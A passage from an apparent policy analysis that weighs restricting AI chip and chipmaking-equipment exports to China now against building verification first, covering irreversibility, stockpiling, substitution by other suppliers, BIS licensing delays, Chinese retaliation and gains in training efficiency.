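On these ratings, hawks have a stronger case for acting quickly than reformers have for waiting, because missing chips are harder to recover than a reluctant government's cooperation. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though, and may be too optimistic about regaining cooperation. Barnett also rates broader geopolitical changes as difficult to reverse and says that a U.S.-China conflict could rule out joint inspections for a long time.

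Barnett adds that nobody knows how much spread is too much, so governments should act before they have clear evidence. This supports acting early but doesn't settle which action to take. Hawks would welcome the paper's recommendation to keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, but the paper also recommends tracking chips and negotiating with China. These recommendations would conflict if stricter machine controls made Beijing less willing to negotiate.

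### Five conditions that decide the order

Delaying controls is more dangerous when an export can't be undone. A chip keeps working after a ban, and a chipmaking machine keeps producing new chips. McGuire calls controls on these machines the most decisive leverage the United States has over China in technology, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied equipment. Delay is most dangerous for exports of these machines. Rented computing can still be cut off later, because a government can order the data centre to stop providing it.

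DeepSeek's use of H800s more than a year after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted them is strong evidence that chip sales are hard to undo. The November 2026 rule is only moderate evidence that rentals can be stopped later, because the 90-day deadline BIS set for existing rentals has not arrived.

Barnett would encourage small users to get computing power mainly through remote access, because the chips then stay in a few large data centres that governments can find. The November rule discourages Chinese companies from using remote access. If they replace rented chips with smuggled ones as a result, Washington will no longer be able to cut off their access.

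If Chinese companies learn of the coming ban and stockpile an extra million chips during the year of waiting, the delayed ban takes more than six years, rather than three, to catch up with an unverified ban. Chinese purchases of lithography machines in 2023 are strong evidence of this danger for equipment. *The Case for Export-Control Diplomacy* reports that imports from the Netherlands quadrupled that year, before the new controls fully applied. China then imported a record of about $26 billion in chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2024, while the United States and its partners were discussing whether to tighten their rules.

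If chip buyers had quadrupled their purchases in the same way, waiting would take 13 years to catch up, though Nvidia could hardly have supplied that many chips. The lithography case is a warning for hawks too, because the 2023 rush came after Washington had already restricted American machines. A ban that covers only some suppliers gives buyers a reason to buy quickly from the others.

**How easily other suppliers fill the gap.** If other companies replace the same share of the missing chips under either order, both approaches deny fewer chips, and waiting still takes three years to catch up. That time shortens if an early, unilateral ban leaves room for suppliers that a later, joint ban would have covered. If those suppliers replaced half of the chips denied by the early ban and none of those denied by the joint ban, waiting would catch up in 18 months.

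The delay between the American and allied machine controls in 2022 and 2023 is strong evidence that this can happen with equipment. Even after the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted rules, their companies could still send Chinese factories some parts that American companies could not. The foreign direct product rule could close some of these gaps. But *The Case for Export-Control Diplomacy* warns that the rule works less well where the American part is easy to replace, and that using it more widely gives foreign companies a reason to stop buying American parts.

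Acting alone is safer with AI chips than with machines because the chips are harder to replace. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* says that Chinese chipmakers cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging to build large numbers of AI chips at the American pace. Huawei's limited output in 2026 is only moderate evidence for the same view because outsiders' estimates of it vary widely.

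The licence delays of 2025 are moderate evidence that new rules and licensing compete for the same staff. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported waits of more than 300 days. More than half had lost business because of the delays. Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. BIS's loss of staff and its leadership's close control of licences also slowed the work, so new rules do not explain all of the delay.

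The conflict is smaller when BIS refuses licence applications outright instead of reviewing them case by case. It also depends on the Commerce Department's priorities. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Companies that cannot get an answer from BIS may break a rule by mistake, which adds to its investigators' workload.

Outside auditors would ease the conflict because verification would need fewer of the officials who write the rules and issue the licences. A common platform proposed by Avellar and Grunewald would help in the same way. Companies would upload shipping papers and licences to it, and AI models would do much of the first review.

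A ban may create the pressure that gets governance funded. Smuggling became a scandal because the sales were illegal. Nobody would have indicted the Super Micro defendants for sending servers to China if no licence had been needed. The indictment is moderate evidence that bans lead to demands for enforcement, as is the 3 December hearing, where Mollman found concern among members of both parties about the existing controls. Morrison Foerster likewise discusses the remote-access rule in the context of worldwide attention to diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight.

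The evidence that this pressure produces money is weaker. Congress gave BIS less than half of the increase it had requested for 2026, and had still not passed a 2027 budget when the senators questioned Huang. Even the partial increase took more than three years of chip controls. A hawk can fairly say that reformers would have had a harder time raising money for enforcement if there had been no restriction to enforce. But a ban can also lead to more bans, because announcing one costs less than hiring inspectors. *Hard Then, Harder Now* blames this kind of growth in restrictions for weakening CoCom's enforcement.

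### What the model leaves out

The model counts every chip kept from China as a gain and assigns no value to the lost sale. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would bring in $15 billion a year. Nvidia could lose much less than that if other customers were waiting for the same chips. Macchiavelli emphasises the lost profits, while Girishankar and Borman consider the relative position of American and foreign companies more important. They think a lost sale does the most harm when a foreign competitor makes it instead, so they also want allies to close off other sources of supply.

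It also leaves out retaliation, which could outweigh a modest difference in the number of chips. About two weeks after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for products from cars to weapons. China suspended some of the main provisions when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. In January 2026 it put separate export controls on Japan. CSIS reports that Chinese exports of the affected products to Japan fell by 43 per cent in the first two months, and rare earth shipments by 78 per cent. CSIS does not attribute the Japanese case to chip controls, but the case shows what an ally risks in a dispute with Beijing.

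A restriction that Washington soon withdraws can be worse than either order in the model, restricting first or building governance first. When the United States briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies. Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later, but CSIS says China's urgency to replace American software continued.

The model also gives equal weight to a chip denied in the first year and one denied in the fifth. People who expect decisive AI soon should give much more weight to the early years, while Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* considers the opposite case. Barnett cites estimates that better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, 400,000 smuggled chips could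 do as much after a year as 1.2 million could have done when the smuggled chips arrived. American companies benefit from better methods too, so China would not necessarily catch up. But if the aim is to keep anyone from building a particular dangerous system, the chips that leak out in the first year become more of a problem every year they keep running.
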